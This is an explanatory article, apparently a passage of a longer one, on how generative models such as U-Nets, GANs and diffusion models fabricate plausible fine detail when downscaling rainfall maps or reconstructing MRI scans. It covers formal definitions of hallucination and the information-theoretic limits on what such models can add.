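# Detecting fabricated fine detail in generative model outputs used for decisions

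## How generative models turn coarse data into detailed output

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new data, such as a picture, a paragraph or a weather map, resembling the examples in its training data. People increasingly use these models to add detail to coarse or incomplete data. Some of the added detail follows from the input. The rest is one possibility among many that fit the input about equally well, and the output usually doesn't show which is which. The problem occurs in medical scans, satellite images, photographs offered as evidence, and text. In climate science it has become an open dispute, because flood planners and insurers want local rainfall estimates, which global climate models do not produce.

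### Why a global model cannot give a town its rainfall

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates one value per cell for each variable, such as temperature, humidity or rain. Singh, Papalexiou and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive inter-comparison of generative AI models for super-resolution precipitation downscaling*, put the usual cell width at 100 to 200 km, but flood-risk work and adaptation planning commonly need rainfall at about 10 km. Every town in a 100 km cell, which covers 10,000 square kilometres, gets the same rainfall value.

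Storms can be much smaller than a 10,000 square kilometre grid cell. On 16 August 2004 a chain of storms formed along the north coast of Cornwall, in south-west England, and flooded the village of Boscastle. The river catchment above the village covers about 20 square kilometres. *The Boscastle flood of 16 August 2004* (Fenn, Bettess and colleagues, 2005) gives a corrected total of 183 mm in five hours at the nearby Lesnewth gauge, and its radar map shows rainfall dropping sharply on either side of a narrow track. If 183 mm fell on the catchment and none fell on the rest of the grid cell, the cell average would be less than 0.4 mm. The real storms wet more ground than that, but the calculation shows how rain that floods a valley can appear as drizzle on a global grid.

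Even in very large storms, rainfall varies a lot within the area of one grid cell. On 29 October 2024, 771 mm fell at Turís and 243 mm at Utiel, both in the province of Valencia, according to the monthly climate report of Spain's environment ministry (MITECO, *Informe climático mensual*, 2024).

Some global climate models now run on much finer grids, though most still use coarse cells. *The Destination Earth digital twin for climate change adaptation* (Doblas-Reyes, Kontkanen and colleagues, 2026) describes a European system that makes global projections spanning several decades at 5 to 10 km. It needs some of Europe's most powerful supercomputers.

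### Downscaling

Downscaling means deriving local or regional information from larger-scale models or data. *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary to the physical-science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives two main methods.

Dynamical downscaling uses more physics. Typically, scientists run a regional climate model, which simulates the atmosphere over a limited area on a fine grid, and the global model supplies the conditions at the edges. The regional model can then represent details the global one misses, such as air rising over a particular mountain range. However, doubling a regional model's resolution can require roughly ten times as much computing, according to *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of downscaling models built around the international Coordinated Regional Climate Downscaling Experiment (CORDEX). Research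 groups therefore run fewer simulations than they would like, and know less about how much the future climate could vary by chance.

Statistical downscaling estimates local weather without simulating the fine-scale physics. Researchers use past records to fit a relationship between the large-scale state of the atmosphere and the weather that local instruments measured, then apply it to the output of a global model. This takes little computation, but the results depend on how many gauges there were and how long they recorded, and on the relationship still holding in a warmer climate.

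Learned downscaling uses a machine-learning model, now usually a deep neural network, to do the fitting. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*. One learns from observations, which makes it a modern form of statistical downscaling. The other, called an emulator, learns from the output of a regional climate model and serves as a fast substitute for it. An emulator can train on simulated future climates, for which there are no observations yet, but it also learns the regional model's errors. The simplest form of learned downscaling is super-resolution, a term from image processing, in which the network tries to rebuild a rainfall map from a coarsened version, often with no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

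Emulators are attractive because they are fast. In *Potential for Machine Learning Emulators to Augment Regional Climate Simulations*, Kendon, Addison and colleagues (2025) see them as a way to produce local climate information with a fraction of the computing. They also list several problems to solve before climate services rely on emulators, including extremes and global models that were not in the training data. Whichever method people choose, the quality of the driving global model still limits the result, according to the IPCC glossary.

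### One coarse value, many fine maps

Suppose a coarse cell averages 10 mm of rain on some day and is divided into four equal fine cells, A, B, C and D. The four amounts must add up to 40 mm, but they could be 10 mm in each cell, 40 mm in A and none elsewhere, or 25 mm in B and 15 mm in D. Averaging discards the information that distinguishes these cases, and no processing of the average alone can recover it.

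Knowledge of the weather narrows down the possible fine maps. Suppose that on days like this one the rain always comes as a single storm, which drops 40 mm on one fine cell and leaves the other three dry, and that the storm is equally likely to be over any of the four. Then only four maps are possible, each with a probability of one quarter. These maps and their probabilities make up the conditional distribution for this coarse input, written p(y | x), the probability of fine map y given coarse input x.

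The conditional mean is the average of all possible maps, weighted by probability. A sample is one map drawn at random from the distribution, so likely maps come up more often than unlikely ones. An ensemble is a set of samples for the same input. Climate scientists also use "ensemble" more loosely for any collection of comparable datasets that spans some source of uncertainty, including runs of different climate models.

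Real problems involve far more than four cells. In the harder of the two tests that Singh and colleagues ran, the network received 64 rainfall values and had to produce 16,384, or 256 fine cells for every coarse one. *Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) concludes that, for problems of this type, a model should learn the conditional distribution of fine fields given the coarse one, because many fine fields reduce to the same coarse field and there is no unique answer to recover.

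Better inputs help locate the rain. The CORDEX benchmark supplies wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) at three levels of the atmosphere, and optionally a map of surface elevation. If cell A contains a mountain and the wind blows towards it, the odds for A go up. But they rarely reach certainty, because the large-scale weather does not fully determine where the rain falls. Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) used similarly rich inputs over France and north-east Spain in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*. They found that good single-answer emulators reach a rank correlation of about 0.83 with the true rainfall after the seasonal cycle is removed (1 would be a perfect ordering).

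### What the three kinds of network produce

A U-Net is a neural network that compresses its input through a series of layers and then expands it, with shortcuts that carry spatial detail from the compressing half to the expanding half. It usually learns by regression. For each training day it outputs one fine map, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference from the true map, averaged over all cells and days.

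The best possible answer to that task is the conditional mean. For a single fine cell, the expected squared error of a prediction g equals the variance of the true value plus (g − m)², where m is the cell's conditional mean. The variance does not depend on g, so the error is smallest when g = m. In the four-cell example, m = ¼ × 40 + ¾ × 0 = 10 mm for every cell, so a perfectly trained U-Net returns 10 mm everywhere. *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) describes the same tendency towards smooth averages in linear models and other older methods.

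A network trained on a different error measure gives a different compromise. Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, trained a single-answer network on absolute error because rare heavy rain dominates squared error and leads to over-smoothed maps. A network trained on absolute error predicts the median instead of the mean. In the example, each cell is dry three times out of four, so its median is zero, and the network would return a completely dry map for a day with a 40 mm storm.

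A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns the coarse input, usually together with a field of random numbers, into a fine map. The critic, or discriminator, receives real and generated fine maps, and in downscaling it can also receive the coarse input. The critic learns to score real maps higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its own maps. No real map in the example has 10 mm everywhere, so the critic could easily identify such a map as generated, and the generator has to learn to put 40 mm in one cell.

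Singh and colleagues used the same network, with the same random numbers among its inputs, as both their U-Net and their GAN's generator. When trained on squared error, the network still converged to the conditional mean despite the random inputs, but when trained against a critic, it produced sharper edges and more textured rain. Since the input held the same information in both cases, the sharpness came from the training objective.

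A GAN with no random input always returns the same fine map for a given coarse input. In the four-cell example, it might put the storm in cell C every time, and a user would have no hint that A, B and D were just as likely. *Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds* (2023) uses such GANs to keep the analysis simple.

A diffusion model produces sharp maps by removing noise. During training, random noise is added to a real fine map in steps, 500 of them in Singh and colleagues' version, until almost nothing but noise is left. The network learns to predict the noise in a partly corrupted map, given the step number and the coarse input. To make a new map, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the coarse input at each step. Different starting noise gives a different map, so the storm may be over A in one run and over D in the next. If the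 model has learned the distribution correctly, each cell gets the storm in about a quarter of the runs.

The U-Net and the GAN each took about 1.3 seconds to process the 12,348 days in the test set, and the diffusion model took an hour and 38 minutes. The outputs matched the theory fairly well. When the input cells were 144 km wide and the target cells 9 km, the U-Net spread the rain into diffuse patches and often lost local storms altogether, while the GAN and the diffusion model produced storms whose shape and texture resembled the real ones.

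Some systems combine the two approaches in separate stages, which makes it easier to see what each contributes. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023) presents CorrDiff, which turns 25 km data into 2 km maps. A U-Net predicts the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the input, and a diffusion model then adds a random correction. In the four-cell example, the U-Net predicts 10 mm in each cell, and the diffusion model might add +30, −10, −10 and −10 mm, which puts the storm in A. Another run might put the storm in C, because the correction is sampled at random. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* (2024) describes its diffusion stage as adding "plausible high-resolution details" to a coarser field.

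A good sample also has to be realistic as a whole map, not only in each cell. Legasa and colleagues tested a model that predicts the chance of rain and the spread of likely amounts for each grid point, then draws every point separately. The statistics at single points were realistic, but the maps were fragmented. The same thing happens with four cells. If each has an independent one-in-four chance of 40 mm, about 32% of the maps have no rain and only 42% have exactly one storm. To address this, Legasa and colleagues fed the point-by-point predictions into a diffusion model, which arranges the rain into coherent patterns.

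### The perfect-model experiment

Downscaled maps are hard to check against reality because an error may come from the downscaling or from the global model, which may have put the weather in the wrong place. To isolate the downscaling error, researchers use a perfect-model experiment, in which the coarse input and the fine truth come from the same simulation or dataset. They average a fine field down to a coarse grid, give the network the coarse version and compare its output with the original.

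Singh and colleagues averaged ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather over land at about 9 km, into cells of 72 and 144 km. In the CORDEX benchmark, Rampal and colleagues averaged the output of regional climate models to about 200 km and tested 40 model configurations on restoring it at about 10 km. They chose this design because global and regional models disagree systematically, which would make the downscaling step harder to judge. The drawback is that the data treated as truth are themselves model output with errors. A network can do very well in such a test and still be wrong about the actual weather, especially when its input comes from a global model with its own errors.

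The four-cell example is a tiny perfect-model experiment, because the coarse value is the exact average of the fine truth. On the day in question one cell gets 40 mm and the others get none, and the input gives no clue as to which. These are the maps that a well-trained U-Net and one run of a well-trained diffusion model would return, in millimetres:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
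| Smooth map (the conditional mean) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One sampled map | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Both maps average 10 mm, which matches the coarse input. The smooth map shows an amount of rain that no cell ever gets on such a day. The sampled map shows a storm of the right size, placed in a randomly chosen cell. Which map should go to a flood planner responsible for a town in one of these four cells?

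## When a plausible detail counts as fabricated

Suppose the storm in the four-cell example fell on cell A, but the flood planner received the sampled map, which shows it over C. The planner would prepare the wrong town. Whether the storm over C counts as fabricated may depend on the definition. Researchers who study such errors, mostly in medical imaging, usually call them hallucinations, but they define them in different ways.

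### Features that are absent from the truth

The simplest definition compares the output with the truth. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but incorrect structures that are absent from the true image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) also counts the removal of an important feature. In its magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) examples, the software added a sulcus (a groove in the surface of the brain) to one scan and erased the evidence of a torn meniscus (a piece of cartilage in the knee) from another. A removed injury can mislead as badly as an invented one, because a patient whose tear disappears from the scan may go without treatment. In the rainfall example, additions and removals always occur together because the total has to stay at 40 mm, so an extra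 storm over C means a missing storm over A.

Other errors look different. If the truth is 40 mm in A and nothing elsewhere, they might look like this, in millimetres:

| Error | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D | Average | One of the four possible maps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 41 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 | No |
| Blur | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Bias | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Omission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
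| Fabrication | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

Noise is random scatter, and blur spreads a feature over its surroundings. Bias is an error in the same direction every time, in this case 20% too little rain. Only the fabricated map both matches the coarse input and looks like a real day. In a medical scan, an omission can also match the measurements and look real if the missing lesion left almost no trace in them.

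Fabricated features look right, so even specialists struggle to mark them. When Kim and colleagues had two experts mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want more than 0.60. Standard image-quality scores also missed the problem. On industrial photographs and brain scans, three common scores ranked hallucinated images above slightly blurred ones with the correct content.

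### Errors in the part that nobody measured

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, meaning how strongly the image contains patterns of each width and orientation. Fast scans skip many of these frequencies, and software fills them in. Working back from measurements to the thing measured is an inverse problem, which is ill-posed if the measurements do not determine a single, stable answer. Downscaling is also an ill-posed inverse problem.

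In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) separate hallucinations from other errors by splitting the true image into two parts, θ = θ_meas + θ_null. They write the measurement as g = Hθ + n, where θ is the true image as a list of pixel values, H is a matrix that describes the scanner and n is noise. The data determine θ_meas reliably. θ_null consists of patterns that H turns into zero, or into something too faint to recover from the noise. These patterns make up the generalized null space of H.

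In the rainfall example H is the averaging step. The storm over A splits like this:

(40, 0, 0, 0) = (10, 10, 10, 10) + (30, −10, −10, −10)

The second part, the null part, averages to zero, so it does not affect the coarse value. A storm over C has the same measured part but a different null part, (−10, −10, 30, −10).

Bhadra and colleagues define one hallucination map for each part. The map for the measured part is the measured part of the reconstruction minus the image that the data alone support. The null-space map is the reconstructed null part minus the true null part, at every pixel where the reconstruction has put something. Only the null-space map requires knowing the truth. If the model puts the storm over C when it really fell on A, the null-space map is (−40, 0, 40, 0), which shows a storm removed from A and inserted in C.

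The smooth map, with 10 mm in every cell, has no null part, so both of its hallucination maps are empty even though all four cells are wrong. This is because the definition is meant to isolate errors that come from the method's prior assumptions about what images look like. Bhadra and colleagues point out that an image with no hallucinations in this sense can still contain artifacts.

Kim and colleagues call an error an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the measurements and an extrinsic hallucination if it agrees with them. A map with 60 mm over C would have an intrinsic hallucination, since its average is 15 mm instead of 10. A map with 40 mm over C has the right average, so its error would be extrinsic. A consistency check catches intrinsic hallucinations, but finding extrinsic ones requires the true values or outside knowledge.

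Unmeasured detail can be correct. Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the measurements, and trained a U-Net on 2,500 brain images from adults. On new adult scans, the U-Net recovered fine structures that two methods without training data smoothed away, and it had fewer null-space errors. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different scanners, this advantage largely disappeared, and the U-Net's images contained false structures. The training data helped the network fill in the unmeasured part correctly, as long as the new scans resembled the training scans.

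The simulation also included a random disturbance that imitated errors in the model of the scanner, which produced a distinct false structure in the output of all three methods. Bhadra and colleagues do not count this structure as a hallucination, because it came from the measurements and not from a prior. Either kind of error would mislead a radiologist, so the definition is more useful for explaining errors than for ranking them by harm.

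### Detail transfer

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define a hallucination as a detail that a method wrongly carries over from one possible truth to another. The measurement is y = f(x) + e, and the definition uses these symbols:

- x is the truth, and M₁ is the set of all realistic truths, such as all the brain scans that real patients could have.
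- f is the forward map, which turns a truth into a noise-free measurement. In downscaling it is the averaging.
- e is the noise. It belongs to a set E, which contains all noise smaller than a limit ε.
- φ is the decoder, meaning the reconstruction method, and φ(y) is the set of outputs it gives for the measurement y, which may hold one output or several.
- d(φ(y), x) is the distance from x to the farthest output in φ(y).
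- x_det is the false detail, and η is a positive number that gives the size of the hallucination.
- V is the part of E for which the error occurs.

The decoder hallucinates the detail x_det, of size η, on the truth x if all of the following hold:

1. x + x_det is in M₁, so the image with the false detail is realistic.
2. For every e in V, d(φ(f(x) + e), x + x_det) ≤ η and d(φ(f(x) + e), x) ≥ η. The outputs stay close to the image with the false detail and at least η away from the truth.
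3. For at least one e₀ in V, x + x_det is one of the outputs in φ(f(x) + e₀).

The GAN with no random input always puts the storm in C. On a day when the storm fell on A, the detail x_det is (−40, 0, 40, 0), and x + x_det is the realistic map with the storm over C. If distance means the sum of the absolute differences over the four cells, the output is 0 away from that map and 80 away from the truth, so the definition holds for every η up to 80. A detail can have negative values, so the definition covers removed features as well as invented ones.

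The definition needs a sensible threshold for η. Iagaru and colleagues tested the definition on images of handwritten digits that a network had sharpened from small, blurry versions. For two hallucinated digits, the largest η that satisfied the definition was 0.85 and 0.90. For a digit that the network reproduced accurately, the largest η was still 0.37, because the strokes differed slightly. Someone has to decide how large a difference matters before the definition can be used to separate a wrong digit from a slightly thicker stroke. Iagaru and colleagues leave that decision to experts in each field, and accept that hallucination is a fuzzy concept.

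### Why ill-posed problems force these errors

Suppose two realistic truths, x and x′, give exactly the same measurement. A method that returns one answer must return the same answer z for both. By the triangle inequality,

‖z − x‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a difference. The two errors must add up to at least the distance between the truths, so a method that is perfect on x is wrong on x′ by the full distance. The storm over A and the storm over C are 80 apart, which means a method that gets the A days exactly right is off by 80 on the C days. The smooth map is off by 60 on every day, so its worst error is smaller, but it is never right.

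The argument also works when the two measurements are only nearly the same. If they differ by a small amount δ and a method recovers both truths, x and x′, to within η, its two outputs must differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. The output therefore changes at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/δ times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as δ shrinks. Ordinary measurement noise can then push the method from one answer to the other, making a tumour appear or vanish.

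Gottschling, Antun and colleagues built their theory on this argument in *The troublesome kernel* (2020; later version in *SIAM Review*, 2025). They say a method lacks "kernel awareness" if it recovers two images whose difference lies in or near the null space, also called the kernel. Typical training produces such methods because it rewards the network for accuracy on every training image, including pairs whose measurements are nearly identical. The problem does not depend on the network's architecture, and no simple change to training removes it.

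They also found that these failures are not rare. In one test, they added random noise to the input of an MRI network 100 times and kept the worst result, which contained a false dark area. They got a false dark area again from 20 new draws and from a single new draw. In another test, a network trained to reconstruct ellipses received an image that also contained a bird and a logo. The network washed out the unfamiliar detail and distorted the familiar ellipse above it.

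Sparse regularisation, an older method that uses no training data, was much more stable in these tests. Researchers disagree about how general this result is. Buğday and colleagues cite one study in which older methods and neural networks were both vulnerable to small changes designed to cause errors, and another in which the networks were resilient.

Iagaru and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear forward maps and worked out exactly when detail transfer happens. Most of their results concern consistent decoders, whose outputs, when passed back through f, match the measurement to within the noise limit ε.

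A consistent decoder, whose output must reproduce the measurement to within ε, can only hallucinate details that are almost invisible in the measurements. Suppose it receives f(x) + e₀, where the noise e₀ has size at most ε, and returns x + x_det. Then f(x + x_det) is within ε of the measurement, which is itself within ε of f(x), so f(x + x_det) and f(x) differ by at most 2ε.

The necessary and sufficient conditions come from writing one measurement in two ways. Let Δ = f(x + x_det) − f(x). Then

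f(x) + e = f(x + x_det) + (e − Δ),

so the same numbers could come from x with noise e, or from x + x_det with noise e − Δ. Assume that the decoder is consistent, that its outputs are realistic, and that η is at most half the size of x_det. Then it hallucinates x_det on x if and only if it is very accurate on x + x_det. More precisely, for every noise value e − Δ with e in V, its outputs must be within η of x + x_det, and for at least one of these values that lies in E, x + x_det itself must be among them. Being right about one truth is the same thing as being wrong about the other. This makes it possible to look for hallucinations without knowing the truth for a new scan. It's enough to find an image that the method recovers accurately, together with a realistic variant that would give nearly the same measurement.

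A further theorem shows that some hallucination is unavoidable. The feasible set of a measurement contains all the realistic truths that could have produced it, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them. In the rainfall example, the feasible set is the four storm maps and its diameter is 80. Suppose a decoder is consistent and realistic, and its outputs for one measurement differ from each other by no more than η, where η is less than half the diameter. Then it hallucinates a detail of size η on at least one truth in the feasible set. A realistic decoder whose output hardly changes with noise has the same problem, so training with added noise, which people use to make networks more stable, does not prevent hallucinations. Shrinking the feasible set does help, for example by measuring more. For rainfall, this could mean giving the model wind and elevation as well as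 the coarse rain.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The closest pairs of blurry images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the noise was large enough to make some of them indistinguishable. The network trained without noise did not hallucinate on any of the first 100 test images. The one trained at 0.3 hallucinated on some, and the one trained at 0.6 hallucinated more often and more severely.

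### What the theorems assume

Gottschling and colleagues assume a linear forward map and fewer measurements than unknown pixels, which fits a fast MRI scan or an averaged rainfall field. Iagaru and colleagues allow other continuous forward maps, but assume that noise is added to the measurement and never exceeds a fixed limit. They also assume that the outputs are realistic, which nobody can guarantee in general. Researchers know the set of realistic truths only through examples, so any diameter they calculate from data can be too small.

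Iagaru and colleagues searched real data for different brain images with nearly the same measurements. They used more than 16,500 slices from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scan data, with seven out of eight measurements removed. No two slices had measurements close enough for noise to explain the difference, so the researchers built pairs themselves. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part of it that the scanner would have measured, and blended the rest into another scan.

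A pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in a small gland in the brain, still looked real after the researchers removed the part of it that left a trace in the measurements, but it was missing from the U-Net's reconstruction. A mass, by contrast, left a clear trace and no longer looked like itself without that part, so a consistent method could not have invented it in its original form. In another test, the researchers swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 usable pairs. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was usually larger than the minimum the theorem allows, but of the same order of magnitude. How far these results apply to patients depends on whether the constructed scans could belong to real people.

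The theorems also leave out probability. Suppose the storm falls on A on 97 out of 100 such days. A method that always returns A would be right on those 97 days but would still count as hallucinating on the other three. A planner would treat that case very differently from one where all four cells are equally likely. The two cases differ in their conditional distributions, which the feasible set does not record.

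### Evidence from medical scans

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed MRI images from incomplete scan data. According to Iagaru and colleagues, even the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations.

A clinical study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* compared standard brain scans with accelerated scans that used Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction tool. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and the same as or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, the separate image series in an MRI examination. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts, and in 27.3% artifacts were more pronounced. Anatomy was harder to make out in the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. In two patients, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations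 showed no lesion there.

The 84.8% is weaker evidence that hallucinations are common in MRI than Iagaru and colleagues take it to be, because an artifact is any visible flaw, and many flaws look nothing like anatomy or disease. The temporal-lobe cases clearly meet the definition of a hallucination, but the figures do not show how many of the other new artifacts do. They do show that a general quality rating can be high while new artifacts are common.

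*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) reported more reassuring results. Raters comparing artifacts had no significant preference between deep-learning and conventional scans (mean rating 3.06, 95% confidence interval 3.00 to 3.13). The researchers saw no clear case of a scan hiding disease, but they did find a pattern of vertical bands specific to the deep-learning scans. Some of their colleagues prefer to combine both kinds of scan in case something goes missing. A study of one group of patients can't rule out a rare error, especially one that matters only when a small lesion is present.

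The amount of acceleration probably explains part of the difference between studies. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn of "invented or disappearing lesions" at very high acceleration. This fits the theory, since a faster scan collects less data and leaves a larger null space for the software to fill.

To induce hallucinations, Buğday and colleagues searched for tiny changes to the raw data of fastMRI knee and brain scans that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of the image and leave the rest unchanged. They found such changes for both networks they tested, a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, and the altered inputs looked the same as the originals. Three standard quality scores could not reliably separate the reconstructions with a false line from the others. The experiment shows that the networks are fragile, but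 it does not show how often ordinary noise would have the same effect, because the researchers designed the changes to cause errors.

### The same sample, with and without a label

In the planner example, the storm fell on A, but the diffusion model drew a map with the storm over C. The planner could receive that map alone, as the rainfall for the day, or with the other three possible maps and a note that each of the four has a probability of one quarter. The map is the same in both cases.

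If a fabricated feature is any realistic feature absent from the truth, the storm over C is fabricated in both cases. The null-space map is also the same in both, (−40, 0, 40, 0). The detail transfer definition gives different results because it applies to the whole set of outputs. With one map in the set, it holds for every η up to 80. With all four maps, the farthest is 80 away from the storm over C, so the definition fails for every η below 80, including all the values the theorems cover.

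This also came up with real data when Iagaru and colleagues tested a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images from 10 m to 2.5 m. They generated 11 versions of the same scene. In one example, the outputs met the conditions of their theorem only after they kept just 7 of the 11. They note that anyone could discard all but one. The remaining image would then be a clear case of detail transfer, although the model had not changed.

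The simpler definitions miss fabricated detail that happens to be correct. If the model puts the storm over A on a day when it really falls there, everything in the map matches the truth and the null-space map is zero. But the input gave no more support for A than for B, and on similar days the model will be wrong three times out of four, so one correct map is not a good reason for a planner to trust it.

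For decisions, the most useful definition of fabricated detail is a realistic feature that is presented as fact but is either absent from the truth or unsupported by the evidence. The storm over C is fabricated if the planner receives it as the day's rainfall, and so is the storm over A, which is right only by luck. Neither is fabricated if its map is presented as one of four equally likely maps and the four really are equally likely. If storms on such days hit A half the time, the maps are fine but the stated probabilities are wrong.

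## Does learned downscaling add information?

If a detail is fabricated whenever the evidence does not support it, a sceptic can argue that all the detail in a downscaled map is fabricated:

1. The coarse input does not determine the fine field.
2. The model receives only the coarse input, plus whatever it learned in training.
3. Nothing it learned in training concerns this particular day.
4. So the fine detail in its output holds no information about this day beyond what the coarse input already held.

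### The data-processing inequality

The step to the conclusion rests on a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let F be the true fine field on some day, C the coarse input and G the generated map. The mutual information I(F; C) is the average number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about F. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. There are two ways to add up what C and G together reveal about F, and they must agree:

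I(F; C) + I(F; G | C) = I(F; G) + I(F; C | G)

The term I(F; G | C) is what G reveals about F to someone who already knows C. It is zero, because once C is fixed, G depends only on the model's weights and its random numbers, and neither has any connection with what happened that day (as long as the day was not in the training data). The last term, I(F; C | G), cannot be negative. Therefore

I(F; G) ≤ I(F; C)

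In the four-cell example, the storm's position is uncertain by two bits, and the coarse value of 10 mm gives no information about it. By the inequality, a generated map also gives no information about the position, however realistic its storm looks. This holds for a U-Net, a diffusion model, or a forecaster who has only the coarse map.

The theorem is not in dispute. The premises need more care, starting with how much a real coarse input leaves open.

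### The Himalayas and the Amazon

Whether learned downscaling adds information varies greatly from place to place. Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to turn global forecasts at 100 km resolution into forecasts at 30 km (*Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*). They used 20,160 pairs of past forecasts, each pair starting from the same observed weather, and set aside the 2023 forecasts for validation.

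Over the Amazon rainforest, the coarse state of the atmosphere only weakly determines the small-scale wind and temperature. The diffusion model generated varied small-scale patterns there, all consistent with the large-scale flow, whereas a model trained on squared error tends to return a smooth field. Over the Himalayas, the diffusion model differed little from a model that gives a single answer, because the coarse input already determined much of the fine structure. A valley, for example, affects the temperature in the same place every day.

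The Himalayan result was similar when the researchers removed the elevation map from the network's inputs. They suggest that the network inferred the terrain from other variables, such as near-surface temperature. It also received the latitude and longitude of every point, so it may have learned where the mountains are from 20 years of forecasts.

The contrast rests on example maps from one day into the forecast, and the researchers mention the Himalayan comparison of the two kinds of model without showing it, so the contrast is more an illustration than a measurement. Their scores are consistent with it, though. Against weather-station measurements from February 2024, the downscaled forecasts of near-surface temperature and wind were better than the 100 km forecasts. Higher in the atmosphere, where mountains and coastlines matter less, there was no improvement. The model also did not correct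 the large-scale weather, which it was not meant to do.

For rainfall, *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates* (2025) proposes a way to find the block size at which the coarse value stops being useful. The method takes coarse blocks of increasing size and calculates the correlation between rainfall in the most distant parts of each block. Once the correlation falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.1, the block average gives little indication of the rainfall at any one place in the block. Premise 1 then holds almost completely, and super-resolution has little information to work with.

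### What training contributes

The second premise is correct, but "whatever it learned in training" can be a lot. Suppose the coarse input for the four cells also includes the wind direction. The four possible directions are equally common, and because of the terrain, the storm is most likely to fall on a different cell under each one. With a west wind, for example, it falls on A seven times out of ten and on each of the other cells once in ten. Knowing the wind direction reduces the uncertainty about the storm's position by 0.64 bits, from 2 to 1.36.

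Using those 0.64 bits requires knowing how the wind and the storms are linked. Interpolation, which only spreads coarse values smoothly over a finer grid, does not use the link and returns 10 mm in every cell. A network that has learned the link from past storms can do much better. This is consistent with the inequality, because I(F; C) is the limit for an ideal reader who already knows exactly how coarse and fine weather are related at that place. Real readers are far below that limit, and training can bring a model closer to it.

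Learned downscaling adds no information beyond what a perfect interpretation of the coarse input would provide. But it does add information to the coarse map as a flood planner would use it, wherever terrain, coastlines or the large-scale weather influence the local weather.

The information the planner gets also depends on the form of the output. If the network returns the four probabilities, the planner gets all 0.64 bits. If it returns one sampled map, the storm is in the right cell 52% of the time, and the map holds only about 0.24 bits about the storm's true position, less than half of what the wind provided.

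The same question arises in particle physics. Kakati, Dreyer and Gross (2024), in *Denoising graph superresolution toward improved collider event reconstruction*, used a generative model to sharpen simulated data from a calorimeter, a detector that records the energy of particles in a grid of cells. They then trained one network to identify particles from the coarse cells and another to do so from the sharpened cells. For events with three particles, the network using sharpened cells counted correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the network using coarse cells. It also located particles more precisely, by a factor of 1.5 in one direction and 1.9 in the other, even though both networks had a way to correct for the size of their cells.

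Kakati and colleagues explain that the extra features come from what the model learned about particle showers in general, and that the inequality limits how well it can recover the particular shower that a detector blurred. Their sharpening puts information already in the coarse cells into a form that ordinary software can use. They do not claim that it beats an optimal analysis of those cells.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) considers a classifier that would become optimal with unlimited training data, and proves that for any finite number of training examples, some way of processing the data beforehand improves the classifier's accuracy. The inequality describes what is possible with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, which no one analysing real data has.

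### The older dispute over regional climate models

The same inequality applies to a regional climate model. Its terrain map and physics equations can't create information about a particular day, and neither can a neural network's training. Nobody needs that information in a climate projection, because a day in a simulated 2070 doesn't correspond to any real day. Planners want local statistics, such as how often 40 mm falls on A. A long rain-gauge record can show that one storm in four hits A, even if the coarse value doesn't show where today's storm fell.

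Anyone who thinks regional models are useful therefore can't dismiss learned downscaling because of the inequality alone. But climate scientists have argued for years about whether regional models are useful. In 2012, Pavan Racherla and colleagues reported that a regional model did little to improve a global model's simulation of changes in temperature and rainfall over large regions. René Laprise, a regional modeller, objected that regional models are meant to add features too small for a global model to simulate, such as storms, and that they often improve the frequency distribution and the extremes of rainfall.

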